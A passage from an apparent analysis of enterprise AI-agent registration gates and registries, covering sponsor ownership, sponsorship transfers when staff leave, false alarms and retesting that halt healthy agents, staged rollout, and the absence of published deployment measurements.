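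A compulsory owner field ensures that someone is named, but not that this person takes an interest in the model or agent. Microsoft requires agents to have a sponsor, for example, but a developer in a hurry could name a manager who has barely heard of the agent. Spreadsheet inventories had the same problem, but requiring registration before launch can make it worse because people need a name immediately to get their work running.

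The record of who is responsible for an agent also has to stay correct when staff change jobs or leave. Microsoft's overview of agent governance says that sponsorship passes automatically to a departing sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is notified of this transfer unless the customer sets up notifications. Simform, a software consultancy, reads the detailed instructions differently and concludes that sponsorship transfers only if an administrator has set up a task for it. Customers should test the transfer before relying on it, because agents could stay assigned to someone who has left or pass to a manager who doesn't know about them.

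The insurer could partly address this by ending an agent's access if its new owner does not accept the agent within 30 days. An owner could still defeat the check by accepting without reading anything, but at least someone would have had to respond.

### Stopping legitimate work

When agents must be registered before they can run, an inventory error can stop a working agent the same day, whereas an error in an ordinary inventory may go unnoticed for years. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft gave customers about six weeks to move certain agents to a new registration system. According to Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), any of these agents that customers did not register again would stop functioning, even though nothing was wrong with the agents themselves. The notice did not affect agents built with Microsoft's own tools.

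A mistake does more damage when many agents share an entry. Microsoft lets administrators approve a template once for a whole class of agents, and disabling the template stops them all immediately. That is useful if the template has a security flaw, but very disruptive if someone disables the wrong one. Similarly, Pautsch and colleagues recall how the removal of left-pad, a trivial piece of shared code, disrupted thousands of software projects.

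Narayanan and Nagaraj's design would often stop agents unless the firm had enough reviewers. Their suggested setting allows a 5% false alarm rate for tier 1 agents, so a bank with 20 healthy ones could expect about one false alarm in each monitoring period. A mild alarm prompts a review, but if nobody resolves it within two days, the system stops the agent and everything that depends on it. A false alarm on a Friday evening could therefore stop several healthy agents by Monday.

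A new version of a base model would be even more disruptive. Every agent that used the model would stop until the agent passed its tests again, with no exceptions in tiers 1 and 2. Each tier 1 agent would need at least 500 sample runs, and staff would have to read the records of reasoning from a tenth of them. If eleven tier 1 agents shared a model, staff would have to read at least 550 records before all eleven could restart.

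Firms can reduce these risks by introducing a gate gradually. Microsoft recommends first running agent-blocking rules in report-only mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it (*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*). The insurer could run its gate this way for three months and correct the entries for legitimate agents before enforcing it. The insurer would also need an emergency override that leaves a record and expires within a few days. Otherwise, staff might keep an unregistered agent ready in case the gate failed.

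### Entries without a purpose or a risk rating

Automatic registration spares people a blank form by filling in the details the software already has. Microsoft's platforms can give an agent an identity as soon as someone creates it, and the agent's entry can include its account, permissions and creator. Like a scan, though, automatic registration can't supply the agent's purpose or risk.

Unlike a scan, a gate can collect these facts before it issues credentials. But if the purpose field is compulsory, some people will just type "productivity". The approver has to reject such answers, which takes time and some knowledge of the work. The insurer could let software automatically register low-risk agents, with access only to public information, and require a proper description before an agent could read customer data. Approvers could then spend their time on the entries where a vague answer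 could do harm.

Buying a registry also doesn't settle which department has to review the requests, a kind of question that the international bank never resolved.

### No measured deployment

No organisation appears to have published measurements of how a registration gate affected the accuracy of its inventory. The design papers contain a simulation, a small search experiment and a trial with made-up data. *OpenAgenet* (2026) includes a log from June 2026 in which operators suspended the network's official registrar, resumed it 30 seconds later, and revoked five older nodes. The log shows that operators could use the controls, but it covers the servers that manage registration, not agents doing a company's work.

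Customers' accounts add little information. InfoQ reported that an executive at Southwest Airlines praised AWS's registry for helping teams find and reuse agents, but the published comments include no figures and do not address keeping entries accurate. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not analyse Microsoft's system further until operational data became available.

The products are also new. Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026, Google's registry and gateway in July, and AWS's registry at the end of August. By December, no customer could have used the full version of any of them for a year, so even the earliest entries had not reached their first annual review.
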